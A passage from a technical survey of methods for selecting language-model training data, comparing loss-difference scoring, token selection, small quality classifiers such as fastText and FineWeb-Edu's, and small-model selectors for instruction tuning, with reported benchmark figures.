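The reference model is trained on separate, held-out data, and an example's score is the learner's loss minus the reference model's loss. Here a high score means the example is worth training on. An example the learner already knows might have losses of 0.2 and 0.1, and one with a wrong label might have losses of 4.0 and 3.9. Both score 0.1, so training skips them. An example with losses of 2.5 and 0.6 scores 1.9, because the reference model's low loss shows that it can be learned and the learner's high loss shows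 that it hasn't been yet. At each training step, Mindermann and colleagues drew ten times as many examples as they needed and trained on the top-scoring tenth.

The tests covered image and short-text classification, but not language-model pretraining. On Clothing-1M, a set of over a million web images with many wrong labels, selecting examples by the difference between the two models' losses gave the learner 72% accuracy, compared with 70% for random order. Selecting by one loss alone did worse than random order, giving 65% with the learner's loss and 48% with the reference model's.

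The reference model could be weak, with an accuracy of only 62% on Clothing-1M. On three smaller image collections, a reference model with 21 times fewer parameters than the learner sped up training at least as much as one of the learner's size, although it was 7 to 11.5 points less accurate than the learner. Mindermann and colleagues explain that models of any size have trouble predicting wrong labels from the held-out data, so a small one can still identify them. However, shrinking the reference model does change its ranking. In a test on handwritten digits, reducing the model to a quarter of its size lowered the rank correlation with the most exact version of the score from 0.63 to 0.51.

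### Choosing tokens instead of texts

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) applied the same subtraction to individual tokens. They first tracked token losses as a 1.1B model continued training on mathematical web pages. The loss fell noticeably on only 26% of tokens, while it stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11%, and rose on 12%. Even a useful page therefore contains many tokens that teach the model little.

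For their main experiments, they trained a reference model on 0.5 billion tokens of high-quality mathematics, some of it written by GPT models. The learner then processed the web pages in full but updated its parameters only on the 60 or 70% of tokens where its loss exceeded the reference model's by the most. Compared with ordinary training on the same pages, this raised a 1.1B learner's average on nine mathematics tests from 21.6 to 38.1, and a 7B learner's from 55.8 to 66.2. Because the learner still processes every token, training on 30 or 40% fewer tokens reduces compute by a smaller percentage.

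These gains don't show that small models can select data for larger ones, because each reference model started from the same base model as its learner. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues used a 1.1B reference model for a 7B learner, and the average rose only from 43.5 to 44.4. This 0.9-point gain is far smaller than the 10.4-point gain with Mistral, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the 7B learner in this test was Llama 2.

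### Which methods need the learner

| Method | Subtraction | Models needed for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Moore-Lewis | in-domain model − general model | small models only, before training |
| CoLoR-Filter | target-trained copy − general model | small models only, before training |
| Reducible holdout loss | learner − reference model | the learner, throughout training |
| Rho-1 | learner − reference model | the learner, throughout training |

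Scoring ten examples with the learner for every one kept takes about 3.3 times as much compute as the training step itself. On Clothing-1M, the learner needed so few steps that total compute was still 2.7 times lower, but Lin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kaddour and colleagues that found this kind of selection computationally inefficient. Rho-1 avoids most of the extra compute because training already computes the learner's loss on every token.

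A small model can also stand in for the large model being trained. In *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (2021), an early workshop version of Mindermann and colleagues' method, a small model trains on the selected examples, and its current loss determines what to select next for the large model. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested a similar scheme with their own target data. It averaged 46.1 on the eight tests, or 48.5 when the reference model was first trained on general data. Neither score beat the simpler CoLoR-Filter's.

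### The purpose comes from the target data

In all the experiments with a separate target, people decided what the learner should be good at by choosing the target data, and the small models were used to select more text of that kind. CoLoR-Filter favoured fiction, dialogue and poetry when the target was books, and scientific and encyclopedia-style pages from the same pool when it was test questions. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues used C4 itself as the target, the filter did no better than random selection, in line with the objection in *Cynical Selection*.

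Rho-1 shows a similar dependence on the reference model's training data. When the reference model was trained on curated mathematics, the 1.1B learner's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 6.4% to 29.8%. When it was trained only on the web pages being filtered, the score rose from 6.3% to 7.1%. The second experiment also used a different scoring rule, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the gain depended on the curated data.

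The choice of target also affects comparisons between selectors. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that CoLoR-Filter consistently beat the FineWeb-Edu classifier when each was used to select training data for 680M-parameter models. They say this is unsurprising, because their filter targeted the same tests they used in the evaluation, while the classifier was designed to select educational text in general.

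Mindermann and colleagues' results are a partial exception. Their held-out data came from the same distribution as the training data, and selection still helped because it skipped wrong labels and examples already learned. On C4, however, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that this approach gave only a small gain, far too small to justify the extra computation. Mindermann and colleagues also suggest choosing the held-out data deliberately. For example, a set free of the training data's biases could help the model perform equally well for different groups of people.

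Later work has extended this idea. *ssToken* (2025) adapts token selection to fine-tuning and calls for more practical alternatives to methods that need a reference model. *Loss-Guided Pretraining Data Selection for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses a reference model's loss to choose stretches of numerical data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters training data to keep a model from learning a chosen subject. For the same effect on knowledge of that subject, removing individual tokens damaged the model's other abilities less than removing whole documents did.

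## Small classifiers that judge text quality

CoLoR-Filter and related methods run two language models over every candidate text. A quality classifier makes a similar comparison with one much simpler model. Developers train it to tell examples of good text from ordinary web text, then use it to score every page in the pool by how closely the page resembles the good examples. GPT-3's filter worked this way in 2020, and so do the filters behind several well-known open training sets.

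### How fastText scores a page

A common choice is fastText, a text classifier that Joulin and colleagues introduced in 2016. It scores a document in five steps:

1. List the document's words and every pair of neighbouring words. These are its features.
2. Look up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each feature.
3. Average all the vectors into one.
4. Multiply the average by one set of weights for "good" and another for "ordinary", which gives a score for each class.
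5. Turn the two scores into a probability that the document is good, and keep the document if the probability is above a threshold.

Training adjusts the vectors and the weights together until the classifier sorts most of its examples correctly. This takes little data or computing power. In *FLUX*, a system for cleaning web text, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) used vectors of 100 numbers and five passes over 200,000 example documents.

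Because steps 3 and 4 only average and multiply, the whole calculation reduces to a simple formula:

log-odds of "good" = (1/n) × Σ aᵢ, where aᵢ = (w_good − w_ordinary) · vᵢ

P(good) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Here n is the number of features, vᵢ is the vector of feature i, and w_good and w_ordinary are the two sets of weights. Each feature has a single number, aᵢ, which is the same in every document. The document's score depends only on the average of these numbers. A four-word snippet has seven features, made up of the four words and three neighbouring pairs. If their numbers add up to 14, the average is 2 and the probability is 0.88. If they add up to −21, the average is −3 and the probability is 0.05.

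FastText can detect vocabulary and phrasing, which is often enough to separate an explanation from a sales page, but it cannot represent whether an argument holds together or how context changes a word's meaning. Shuffling a document's paragraphs changes only the few word pairs where the paragraphs meet, so the score barely changes, even if the argument no longer makes sense. A correct proof and a faulty one that use the same words get nearly the same score. The word "bonus" counts the same in a payroll article as in a casino advertisement, so only the surrounding words can separate the two.

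A classifier's probability is useful for ranking pages, but its absolute value means little. According to Gowtham and colleagues, the fastText classifier from DataComp-LM (DCLM) has a threshold of 0.018112, so a page can pass even when the classifier gives it less than a 2% chance of belonging with the good examples. In *FLUX*, they raised this threshold to 0.025119 and added a second fastText classifier with a threshold of 0.76, keeping any page that passed either one. They chose this pair, which kept about 27% of the tokens, by training 530M-parameter models on the data kept under several settings.

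### Where the good examples come from

According to *Luxical* (Merrick, Fang and colleagues, 2025), the DCLM researchers took their good examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset for training AI assistants, and from high-scoring posts on ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The ordinary examples came from a reproduction of RefinedWeb, a web crawl already cleaned with hand-written rules. The classifier therefore learned how helpful answers differ from the average cleaned web page. Language models influenced its judgments by generating the OpenHermes data, although the classifier itself contains no large model.

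This classifier came first in DCLM's own comparison of model-based filters. A 7B model trained on the finished dataset scored 64% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. That was 6.6 points more than an earlier open model, MAP-Neo, with 40% less compute, according to Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*. The result also depends on DCLM's other data processing, including text extraction and the removal of duplicates, so it doesn't measure the classifier alone.

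Gowtham and colleagues compared classifiers while building *Blu-WERP*. For each classifier, they trained a 1B-parameter model on 20 billion tokens the classifier had chosen, then averaged the model's scores on nine tests. Two of the classifiers were BERT and DeBERTa, neural networks that, unlike fastText, take a word's context into account.

| Classifier | What it learned from | Average score |
|---|---|---|
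| fastText | OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5, as in DCLM | 51.37 |
| fastText | web pages most similar to benchmark questions | 53.8 |
| BERT | pages that a 70B Llama model graded highly | 51.28 |
| DeBERTa | existing datasets sorted into three levels of quality | 49.48 |

The choice of examples made more difference than the choice of network. Replacing DCLM's fastText classifier with BERT and a 70B model's grades changed the average by less than 0.1 points, while giving fastText different examples raised it by 2.4. (The paper also gives the highest score as 53.3, which would make the gain 1.9.)

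The winning examples came from benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR. Gowtham and colleagues used a small embedding model to compare about a million web pages with training questions from established benchmarks. The model turns each text into a vector, so that similar texts have similar vectors. They labelled the 10% of pages closest to any question as good and drew the ordinary examples at random from the rest. In *FLUX*, the questions came from the same nine benchmarks used to evaluate the learners. As with CoLoR-Filter, some of the gain therefore probably comes from choosing pages that resemble the tests.

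Seo and colleagues got a less favourable result for fastText. In their experiments on Dolma, it raised a 1.5B learner's average to 7.09, about half the gain from perplexity selection. With a 137M learner, it scored 5.39, slightly higher than perplexity selection. It also reduced symbolic problem solving much less than perplexity selection did, scoring 11.93 with the larger learner, though unfiltered data was still better. The disagreement with DCLM may be partly because every filter kept half the pool, which reduces the advantage of a classifier that is good at finding the very best pages.

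### Small classifiers that copy a large model's grades

FineWeb-Edu relies on a large model's ratings instead of a collection of good examples. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a small classifier reproduces those ratings. The classifier is a 110M-parameter embedding model with a scoring layer on top, and it takes in up to 512 tokens at a time. The usual threshold is a score of 3. According to Gowtham and colleagues, such filters often keep less than 10% of text.

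A similar study by Kong, Gunter and Pang (2024), *Large Language Model-guided Document Selection*, helps to separate the contributions of the large model and the small one. They started with 878 billion tokens of web text that had already passed a perplexity filter and a classifier trained to recognise Wikipedia-like text. They gave Llama-2-chat 70B an extract from each of two million documents and asked whether the extract was educational and engaging for a college student, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer. They then trained a smaller language model to predict these answers, used it to score the entire pool, and kept the top quarter.

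Learners trained on the selected text did better than learners trained on the same number of tokens from the full pool. On nine tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge, a 1B learner's average rose from 48.63 to 51.41 and a 7B learner's from 58.72 to 59.93. The 7B learner's MMLU score rose much more, from 29.98 to 35.51, possibly because the grader was told to look for educational text. The 7B learner needed at most 70% of the compute to match the one trained on the full pool.

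Kong and colleagues then varied the size of the classifier and the size of the grader separately, each time training a 1B learner.

| What varied | Size | Learner's average on nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | 48.63 |
| Small classifier, with the 70B grader | 85M | 50.72 |
| | 302M | 51.10 |
| | 1B | 51.41 |
| Large grader | 7B | 48.13 |
| | 13B | 50.39 |
| | 70B | 51.41 |

The 85M classifier produced about three quarters of the 1B classifier's gain. Replacing the 70B grader with a 7B one eliminated the gain. The 7B grader output "yes" for about 98% of the sample, which left the classifier with very little to learn. The grader did better after Kong and colleagues added five of the 70B model's judgements to its prompt.

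The 85M classifier worked well even though it was a twelfth of the learner's size, while the 7B grader, at seven times the learner's size, was useless as a judge. The small model's weakness mattered only to the extent that it made errors in copying the large model's decisions.

A stronger grader also made the results less sensitive to the wording of the question. Across three versions of the question, the standard deviation of the learner's average score was 0.57 points with the 13B grader and 0.24 with the 70B grader.

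### A chain of three models in Turkish

A very simple classifier can struggle to copy judgments of text quality, and it matters a great deal which judgments it has to copy. Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026), in *MoganBert-TR*, needed a quality filter for Turkish web text and found none. Hand-written rules let through pages that were grammatical but worthless, such as gambling promotions and text written to rank in search engines. Their first fastText classifier, built on ready-made word vectors, also threw out legitimate short texts.

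They then followed FineWeb-Edu's approach. A large language model graded about 6,000 documents from 0 to 5, and they trained fastText to predict the grades. FastText got only about 54% of the grades right on held-out documents. A Turkish BERT trained on the same grades got 70.7% exactly right and 93.9% right to within one point, but it processed only about 96.5 documents a second, too slow for the full pool.

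One research team put BERT between a large model and fastText. They ran BERT on part of the document pool, collected about 480,000 of its decisions to keep or discard a document, and trained a new fastText classifier on them. On documents BERT had not processed before, the new classifier agreed with BERT's decisions 94.4% of the time. It handled about 8,880 documents a second, roughly 90 times as many as BERT.

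fastText's scores of 54% and 94.4% measure different things, so the rise doesn't show how much it improved. The first classifier chose among six possible answers, while the second chose between two and had about 80 times as many examples. The 94.4% is the second classifier's agreement with BERT, which had learned imperfectly from the large model, so the classifier could copy BERT's mistakes and still score well. fastText and BERT disagree on about one document in 18, although Yılmaz and colleagues describe the speed-up as coming with no loss of accuracy.

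A developer might use fastText even when it is bad at grading, because filtering only requires deciding whether to keep a page. A simple classifier can learn to do that well if a slower model provides enough examples.

### Does a bigger classifier choose better data?

Merrick and colleagues at the data company DatologyAI compared three very different classifiers. They had each one select a tenth of 600 billion tokens from FineWeb, a large set of cleaned web pages, then trained a 3B model on each selection.

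The classifiers were DCLM's fastText model, FineWeb-Edu's 110M network and a new one built on Luxical, the company's embedding model. Luxical counts how often each of about two million common five-token sequences occurs in a document, gives rarer sequences more weight, and passes the result through a small neural network. Merrick and colleagues trained Luxical to reproduce the document similarities computed by a larger embedding model. A second small network turns Luxical's vector for a document into a quality score.

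All three learners had similar average scores on five tests, and all scored well above a learner trained on unfiltered text. Merrick and colleagues report identical MMLU scores of 36.4%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier was much slower than the others, processing 1.6 mebibytes of text a second even with a graphics processor, compared with 19.0 for fastText and 23.1 for the Luxical classifier. Gowtham and colleagues found a larger speed gap in *FLUX*, where classifying 100 billion tokens took 30 minutes with fastText and 1,290 minutes with a 110M BERT model.

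This is good evidence that a developer can use a very simple classifier without an obvious loss. It is weaker evidence about the effect of size, because the three classifiers also learned from different examples and grades. Merrick and colleagues chose the five tests partly because they considered them sensitive to filtering. They recommend treating their results as a demonstration in one setting, with English web text only. Kong and colleagues held the grades constant and found a benefit from larger classifiers, but going from 85M to 1B parameters added just 0.69 points.

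If a classifier's training examples matter more than its network, it is important to choose them well. DCLM drew them from collections that seemed likely to be good, and FineWeb-Edu used a large model's ratings. *MiniCPM4* (MiniCPM Team, 2025) instead measured how candidate examples affected a language model's performance. Training a new model from scratch on each candidate set would have taken too much compute, so the team mixed the candidate text into the last training steps of a nearly finished model and recorded how much it improved. They used the text that helped most as good examples for a classifier, which then filtered FineWeb and a Chinese counterpart.

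This method uses a proxy run to set the standard for a selector. Its advantage is that it defines quality by a measured effect, while the other methods rely on someone's assumption about what good text looks like. However, text that helps a model in its last training steps may differ from text that helps it at the beginning, and the result depends on which tests the team uses to measure improvement. The finished 8B model matched Qwen3-8B with 22% as much training data, but that figure can't be credited to the filter because the team also changed the training method and generated new data for mathematics and code.

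### Style mistaken for quality

A classifier that learns from examples may learn their style along with their substance. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this by instructing a 72B language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nemotron-CC, another open dataset.

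All three classifiers gave higher scores to the rewritten pages. FineWeb-Edu's average rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages of the other two rose from just under 1.2 to about 1.6. At a threshold of 3, between 5 and 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier. The effect appeared in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. They point out that someone who wanted to plant material in a training set could use the same trick to get it past the filter.

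The classifier overrates polished prose partly because the large model that supplied the grades does too. Three master's students each graded 100 of the pages by the same rules as that model, Llama 3.1 70B, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower. The sample is unrepresentative, because the researchers drew it from the pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting. Still, the gap suggests that a classifier could overrate polished prose even if it copied its grader perfectly.

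A clear, well-organised page may teach a model more than a messy one with the same information, in which case the classifiers are right to score it higher. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz cite earlier projects that rewrote web text in Wikipedia's style to improve it as training data. Their experiment shows that presentation alone can change a filter's decision, but it doesn't show that models trained on the extra pages get worse. They also didn't test a fastText classifier, which is probably susceptible too because it relies on little besides word choice and phrasing.

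A classifier's preference for one style does more harm when it removes whole kinds of text. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) warns that classifiers may discard good writing in dialect or colloquial language. Filtering can also favour some subjects over others, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier gives science pages some of its highest scores. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites a 2021 experiment by Gao, which found that very strict filtering could lower performance on a wide range of tasks because the filter's target represented those tasks poorly. Kong and colleagues' 1B learner improved as they cut the share of text they kept to 25%, then got slightly worse at 20%.

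### Better test scores without closer resemblance

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025), first released as *The Data-Quality Illusion*, presents evidence against the usual explanation for these filters, which is that they find web pages resembling the good examples and that a learner benefits from training on more text of that kind. The researchers used a logistic regression on document embeddings to filter RedPajama-V2, a very large web crawl. They trained 350M-parameter learners on increasingly strict selections, using several different sets of good examples.

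Stricter selection generally raised the learners' accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. With most sets of good examples, the learners' loss on those examples fell at first and then rose, which suggests that stricter selection did not keep making the selected text more like them. On two of the sets, learners trained on the most strictly selected text had a higher loss than a learner trained on unfiltered text. Loss and accuracy improved together only when the good examples were ARC-Easy questions.

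The explanation comes from what a classifier computes. If p_good(x) is the probability of a document among the good examples and p_web(x) is its probability in the pool, an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of each gives the score

score(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

The classifier's score depends only on the ratio between a page's probability among the good examples and its probability on the web, which Moore and Lewis also estimated, using two language models. Suppose one type of page makes up 4% of both the good examples and the web, while another makes up 1% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web. The first type scores 0.5 and the second 0.91, although the first is four times as common among the good examples. The classifier favours pages that are unusual for the web, so strict selection leaves out much of what the good examples and the web have in common.

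Nait Saada and colleagues used a quality classifier to sort one set of good examples into ten groups by score. As selection became stricter, models trained on the selected text got steadily better at predicting the top group and much worse at predicting the bottom one. The top group was also closest to the ARC-Easy benchmark. Fine-tuning a 1.3B model on that group improved its ARC-Easy score, whereas fine-tuning on the same amount of text from the whole set did not. In effect, the classifier filtered out the weaker good examples as well as most of the web.

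They also tried a method that does aim to match the good examples as a whole. It gave a lower loss on those examples, as expected. But when the examples were OpenOrca, a set of questions with model-written answers, the classifier gave better test scores.

In another experiment, they ranked the pool with a classifier trained on OpenOrca and treated the top 20% as a new, much larger set of good text. A learner trained directly on this set reached 50.1% accuracy. They then trained a second classifier with the set as its good examples, and a learner trained on the top 1% of that classifier's ranking reached 53.8%. They interpret this as evidence that filtering can beat training on high-quality data even when such data is plentiful. However, the "high-quality" set was itself filtered web text, so the experiment mainly shows that a much stricter second filter improved on a loose first one. It doesn't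 show that filtered web pages beat a large body of carefully edited text.

Finally, Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether the classifier's scores track quality in a more general sense. They proposed that one dataset is better than another if training on it gives a lower loss even on the other dataset's text. This can happen because training is imperfect, and cleaner text can make patterns easier to learn. When they shuffled the tokens in some documents to make the text worse, the cleaner versions mostly passed this test, but datasets with higher classifier scores did not pass it consistently. They conclude that such classifiers mainly bring the training data closer to what the benchmarks measure.

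That still benefits a developer who wants higher scores on those benchmarks. Ankner and colleagues found a similar split between test scores and loss when they selected data by perplexity. This split limits what "quality" can mean here. Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using these filters to remove bad text on a large scale, and advise against using them to find a small "golden" subset. Their results on this point are mixed. Keeping only the top 1% produced the better learner in the two-stage experiment, but very strict selection for mathematical web pages lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy.

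## Choosing instruction-tuning examples with a small model

An instruction-tuning example consists of a request and a response, and its value depends on how well they fit together. A quality classifier that scores text as a single block, as a web filter does, might pass a fluent paragraph about volcanoes even if it is a useless answer to a question about train times. Instruction-tuning datasets are also far smaller than web crawls. Alpaca, a popular one, has 52,000 examples, so a developer can easily train on all of it. Selection is worthwhile if a well-chosen subset produces a better model than the full dataset, or an equally good one in less time.

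### The instruction-following difficulty score

Li and colleagues used a score from their own earlier work, called instruction-following difficulty (IFD). A language model computes the perplexity of the response twice, once with the instruction in front of it and once without:

IFD = perplexity(response | instruction) / perplexity(response)

A low score means the instruction makes the response much easier to predict. A score just under 1 means the instruction barely helps, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of a difficult example. The perplexities below are invented.

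| Invented example | With instruction | Without instruction | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put this sentence in the past tense", with the corrected sentence | 3 | 30 | 0.10 |
| "Write a story about a lighthouse keeper", with a story | 18 | 20 | 0.90 |
| "What is the capital of Peru?", with a recipe for soup | 14 | 10 | 1.40 |

The corrected sentence repeats most of the words in the instruction, so its perplexity falls by a factor of ten. Knowing that the story concerns a lighthouse keeper rules out few of the thousands of directions it could have taken. In the third example, the question makes the recipe harder to predict than it would be with no context. A score above 1 therefore suggests that the response belongs to a different request. Li and colleagues keep the examples with the highest scores below 1, which should remove many such mismatches, but a mismatched pair that scores 0.98 would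 still rank at the top.

The logarithm of the IFD score is the average loss with the instruction minus the average loss without it. This difference is similar to Moore and Lewis's score, but it uses one model in two contexts instead of two models.

The subtraction matters a great deal. When Li and colleagues selected 5% of Alpaca by GPT-2's perplexity alone, a model trained on that subset lost heavily to one trained on all the data. When they selected by IFD instead, still using GPT-2, the resulting model beat the one trained on all the data.

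### Superfiltering

Li and colleagues used the 124M version of GPT-2 as the selector, with no further training. They scored Alpaca, whose responses came from an early OpenAI model, and Alpaca-GPT4, whose responses came from GPT-4. They kept the top 5, 10 or 15% of each (2,600, 5,200 or 7,800 examples) and trained 7B and 13B LLaMA2 models for three passes over the selected data.

To compare two models, they had GPT-4 judge pairs of responses to 218 test instructions, showing each pair in both orders because judges tend to favour one position. Their winning score is

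(wins − losses) / number of instructions + 1

A score of 1 means that wins equaled losses, and a score of 1.133 means that wins exceeded losses by 13.3% of the instructions, or 29 out of 218. The table compares each learner with the same model trained on the full dataset. The last two columns give average accuracy on four standard tests of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness.

| Learner and dataset | Winning score, 5% | 10% | 15% | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, 5% |
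|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 1.133 | 1.101 | 1.193 | 55.25 | 55.67 |
| 13B, Alpaca | 1.174 | 1.069 | 1.142 | 58.78 | 60.96 |
| 7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 1.014 | 1.064 | 1.078 | 58.71 | 59.66 |
| 13B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 1.041 | 1.046 | 1.078 | 60.81 | 63.29 |

The selected data did better in every comparison, although several of the margins on Alpaca-GPT4 were tiny. Average accuracy also rose in all twelve settings, by 0.4 to 2.8 points, but the 7B learner's score on MMLU, the test closest to measuring factual knowledge, fell in five of its six settings.

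Li and colleagues also asked three people to compare 7B models' responses to 100 of the instructions, and took the majority vote. With Alpaca, the model trained on 5% of the data won 50 times, tied 18 times and lost 32 times against the model trained on all of it. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this wide would occur about 6% of the time. With Alpaca-GPT4, the model trained on 5% won 49 times, tied 5 times and lost 46 times. This is effectively a draw, which is useful because that model needed a twentieth of the training.

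Filtering the data with GPT-2 took 8 minutes, compared with 161 minutes for LLaMA2-7B, 120 for ChatGPT, and 1,400 for a separate model that rates responses. Li and colleagues point out that GPT-2 was the only selector in their comparison that took less time than the training that followed. In a further experiment, they used GPT-2 to choose 20% of the data and an 80M embedding model to pick a varied tenth of that subset. Training on the resulting 1,040 examples approximately matched training on the full dataset.

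### How much the small selector gives up

The comparison with full data makes the selector look better than it is, because Alpaca is highly redundant. A random 5% of it scored 0.936 against the whole, so almost any small sample comes close. GPT-2's advantage is its margin over the random baseline, but Li and colleagues report that baseline only for the 7B learner on Alpaca. The overlap column below gives the share of each selector's top 5% that LLaMA2-7B also put in its top 5%.

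| Selector | Winning score, 5% | 10% | 15% | Overlap with LLaMA2-7B at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.936 | 0.968 | 0.977 | – |
| GPT-2, 124M | 1.133 | 1.101 | 1.193 | 28% |
| GPT-2-large, 774M | 1.165 | 1.046 | 1.193 | 26% |
| GPT-2-XL, 1.5B | 1.064 | 1.165 | 1.128 | 27% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3B | 1.096 | 1.197 | 1.156 | 38% |
| LLaMA2-7B (self-selection) | 1.303 | 1.330 | 1.294 | 100% |

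Examples chosen by GPT-2 produced a clearly better model than random examples did, but a clearly worse one than examples LLaMA2-7B chose for itself. In direct comparisons, the model trained on GPT-2's selection scored 0.853, 0.761 and 0.927 against the model trained on LLaMA2-7B's. Its score at the 10% budget means it lost 52 more comparisons than it won.

Increasing the selector's size from 124M to 1.5B parameters brought no visible benefit, and the differences among the four small selectors could be noise. Results improved only when the learner scored its own data. Li and colleagues attribute this to the match between selector and learner, but LLaMA2-7B is also by far the largest selector in the table. Testing a 7B selector from another family would have shown whether size or the match was responsible.

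An overlap of 28% is well above the 5% that random choice would give, but nearly three quarters of GPT-2's picks still differed from the learner's own. The overlap rises to 41% when the models select 10% of the data and 49% when they select 15%. On WizardLM, a dataset of more complex instructions, it starts at 42%. Over the whole of Alpaca, the two models' IFD rankings have a correlation of 0.68, so two models can broadly agree about a dataset and still select different examples from the top of their rankings.

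The two selectors did keep similar kinds of task. Li and colleagues extracted the main verb and noun from each instruction in each selector's top and bottom 5%. "Write story" was the most common pair in both top groups, with 119 cases for LLaMA2-7B and 117 for GPT-2, while "rewrite sentence" was the most common in both bottom groups. That may be why GPT-2's selection worked despite the low overlap. If the benefit comes mostly from training on open-ended writing instead of sentence editing, it matters less which stories the selector keeps.

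### Measuring how quickly a small model learns each example

IFD uses a selector with fixed parameters. *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data* describes a method that trains the selector on the pool and records how each example's perplexity falls. For training that lasts n epochs, or passes over the data, the learning percentage of an example in epoch i is

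LP(i) = [P(i − 1) − P(i)] / [P(0) − P(n)]

P(0) is the example's perplexity before training and P(i) its perplexity after epoch i. Suppose one example's perplexity starts at 20, falls to 8 after the first epoch and ends at 5. Its first-epoch learning percentage is 12/15, or 80%. Another example's perplexity starts at 20, falls to 14 and ends at 8, so its percentage is 6/12, or 50%. The model took longer to learn the second example, so that example ranks as harder and is preferred.

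To keep the selection varied, the researchers grouped examples with similar content, making about 1,000 groups from Alpaca, and took the slowest-learned examples from each group. They also tested a shortcut that divides the first epoch's fall by P(0), so the selector trains for only one epoch. It worked about as well as the full formula.

Slowly learned examples made better training data. One test used Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by people, and had GPT-3.5 compare 2.7B models trained on a third of the data with one trained on all of it, based on their responses to 805 instructions. The model trained on the third learned most slowly had a win rate 10 percentage points higher than the model trained on the middle third, and 23 points higher than the model trained on the third learned fastest.

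One test used OPT, a family of models from Meta. When a 350M model selected training data from Alpaca for a 13B model, the 13B model's average win rate was only 1.4 points lower than when it selected its own data. With 10% of the data, it still beat the same model trained on all of Alpaca. A 2.7B selector did as well as self-selection. In another test, Llama-2 13B did 4 points better with data selected by the 7B version than with data it selected itself.

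A win rate measured on 805 instructions has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so neither the 1.4-point loss nor the 4-point gain is firmly established, though the results make a large loss unlikely. The researchers compared the small selectors only with full data, self-selection and ratings by GPT-3.5. They tested random selection only against models that had selected their own data, and those models won between 54 and 59% of the time.

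A 6.7B model trained on data chosen by the 350M model won 50.25% of the time against a model trained on data chosen using GPT-3.5's ratings. With data chosen by the 2.7B model, it won 52.3% of the time. This is a good result for such small selectors, since GPT-3.5 is far more capable.

The researchers read 250 of the hardest examples in Alpaca, selected with Llama-2 7B, and found that six (2.4%) were faulty. By comparison, volunteers removed 0.47% of the full dataset when they cleaned it. As with high perplexity in web text, some examples are slow to learn because the answer is wrong.

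### Grouping examples by their loss curves

In *SmallToLarge (S2L)*, Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024) also train a small model on the pool. They record each example's loss at many points during training and cluster examples whose loss curves are similar, rather than ranking examples by difficulty. The idea is that training on examples in the same cluster has roughly the same effect, so the large model needs only some examples from each cluster.

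The method fills the budget starting with the smallest cluster. At each step, it divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining clusters and draws that many examples at random from the current cluster, or takes the whole cluster if it is smaller. Suppose there are three clusters of 20, 50 and 500 examples and a budget of 90. An equal share is 30, so the method takes all 20 examples from the first cluster. It then splits the remaining 70 places equally, taking 35 examples from each of the other two. The largest cluster makes up 88% of the pool but only 39% of the selection, which leaves more room for rare kinds of problem.

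Yang and colleagues prove that examples with similar loss curves on the small model change the large model's parameters in similar directions. The proof assumes that each example's curve is also similar on the two models, so it can't show that the small model is a good substitute for the large one. They also show cases where the losses of examples clustered with a 70M model rose and fell together when a 2.8B model trained on them, although the curves sometimes had a different shape than on the 70M model.

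The main experiments used MathInstruct, a set of 262,040 mathematics problems with solutions, and a 70M selector from the Pythia family. A 410M learner trained on 30,000 selected examples did better than one trained on the full set. Across six tests, this selection method scored an average of 4.7 points higher than the best competing method. Every other method did worse than random choice when selecting 30,000 examples. The competing methods used the learner itself as the selector.

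A larger learner, the 2.7B model Phi-2, trained on 50,000 examples.

| Training data for Phi-2 | MATH accuracy (%) | Average of six tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 16.1 | 38.5 |
| Random 50,000 | 30.1 | 54.1 |
| S2L's 50,000 | 32.6 | 57.3 |
| All 262,040 | 32.6 | 57.7 |

S2L came within half a point of the full dataset and beat random choice by 3.2 points. The main gain in the abstract is 16.6 points on MATH, a test of competition problems, but a random sample of the same size gained 14. S2L also didn't shorten training, because every model in the table that received further training took the same number of steps. Those with 50,000 examples went through them about 16 times.

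The claim that the selector can be 100 times smaller than the learner depends on a separate test with Llama-2-7B, in which Yang and colleagues kept half of MathInstruct and also halved the training. The learner averaged 48.2, compared with 50.4 for the full dataset. Most of the loss came from one test of simultaneous equations, where accuracy fell from 50.2% to 31.9%. They did not train Llama-2-7B on a random half, so it is unclear whether the 70M selector's choices helped at all with this difference in size.

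The other main S2L experiment trained a 1B model to summarise radiology reports and included random selection as a comparison. With 30,000 of about 61,500 examples chosen by S2L, the model did better than with the full dataset on two of three measures and roughly as well on the third. With 30,000 chosen at random, it did worse than with the full dataset on all three.

### Small selectors for mathematics

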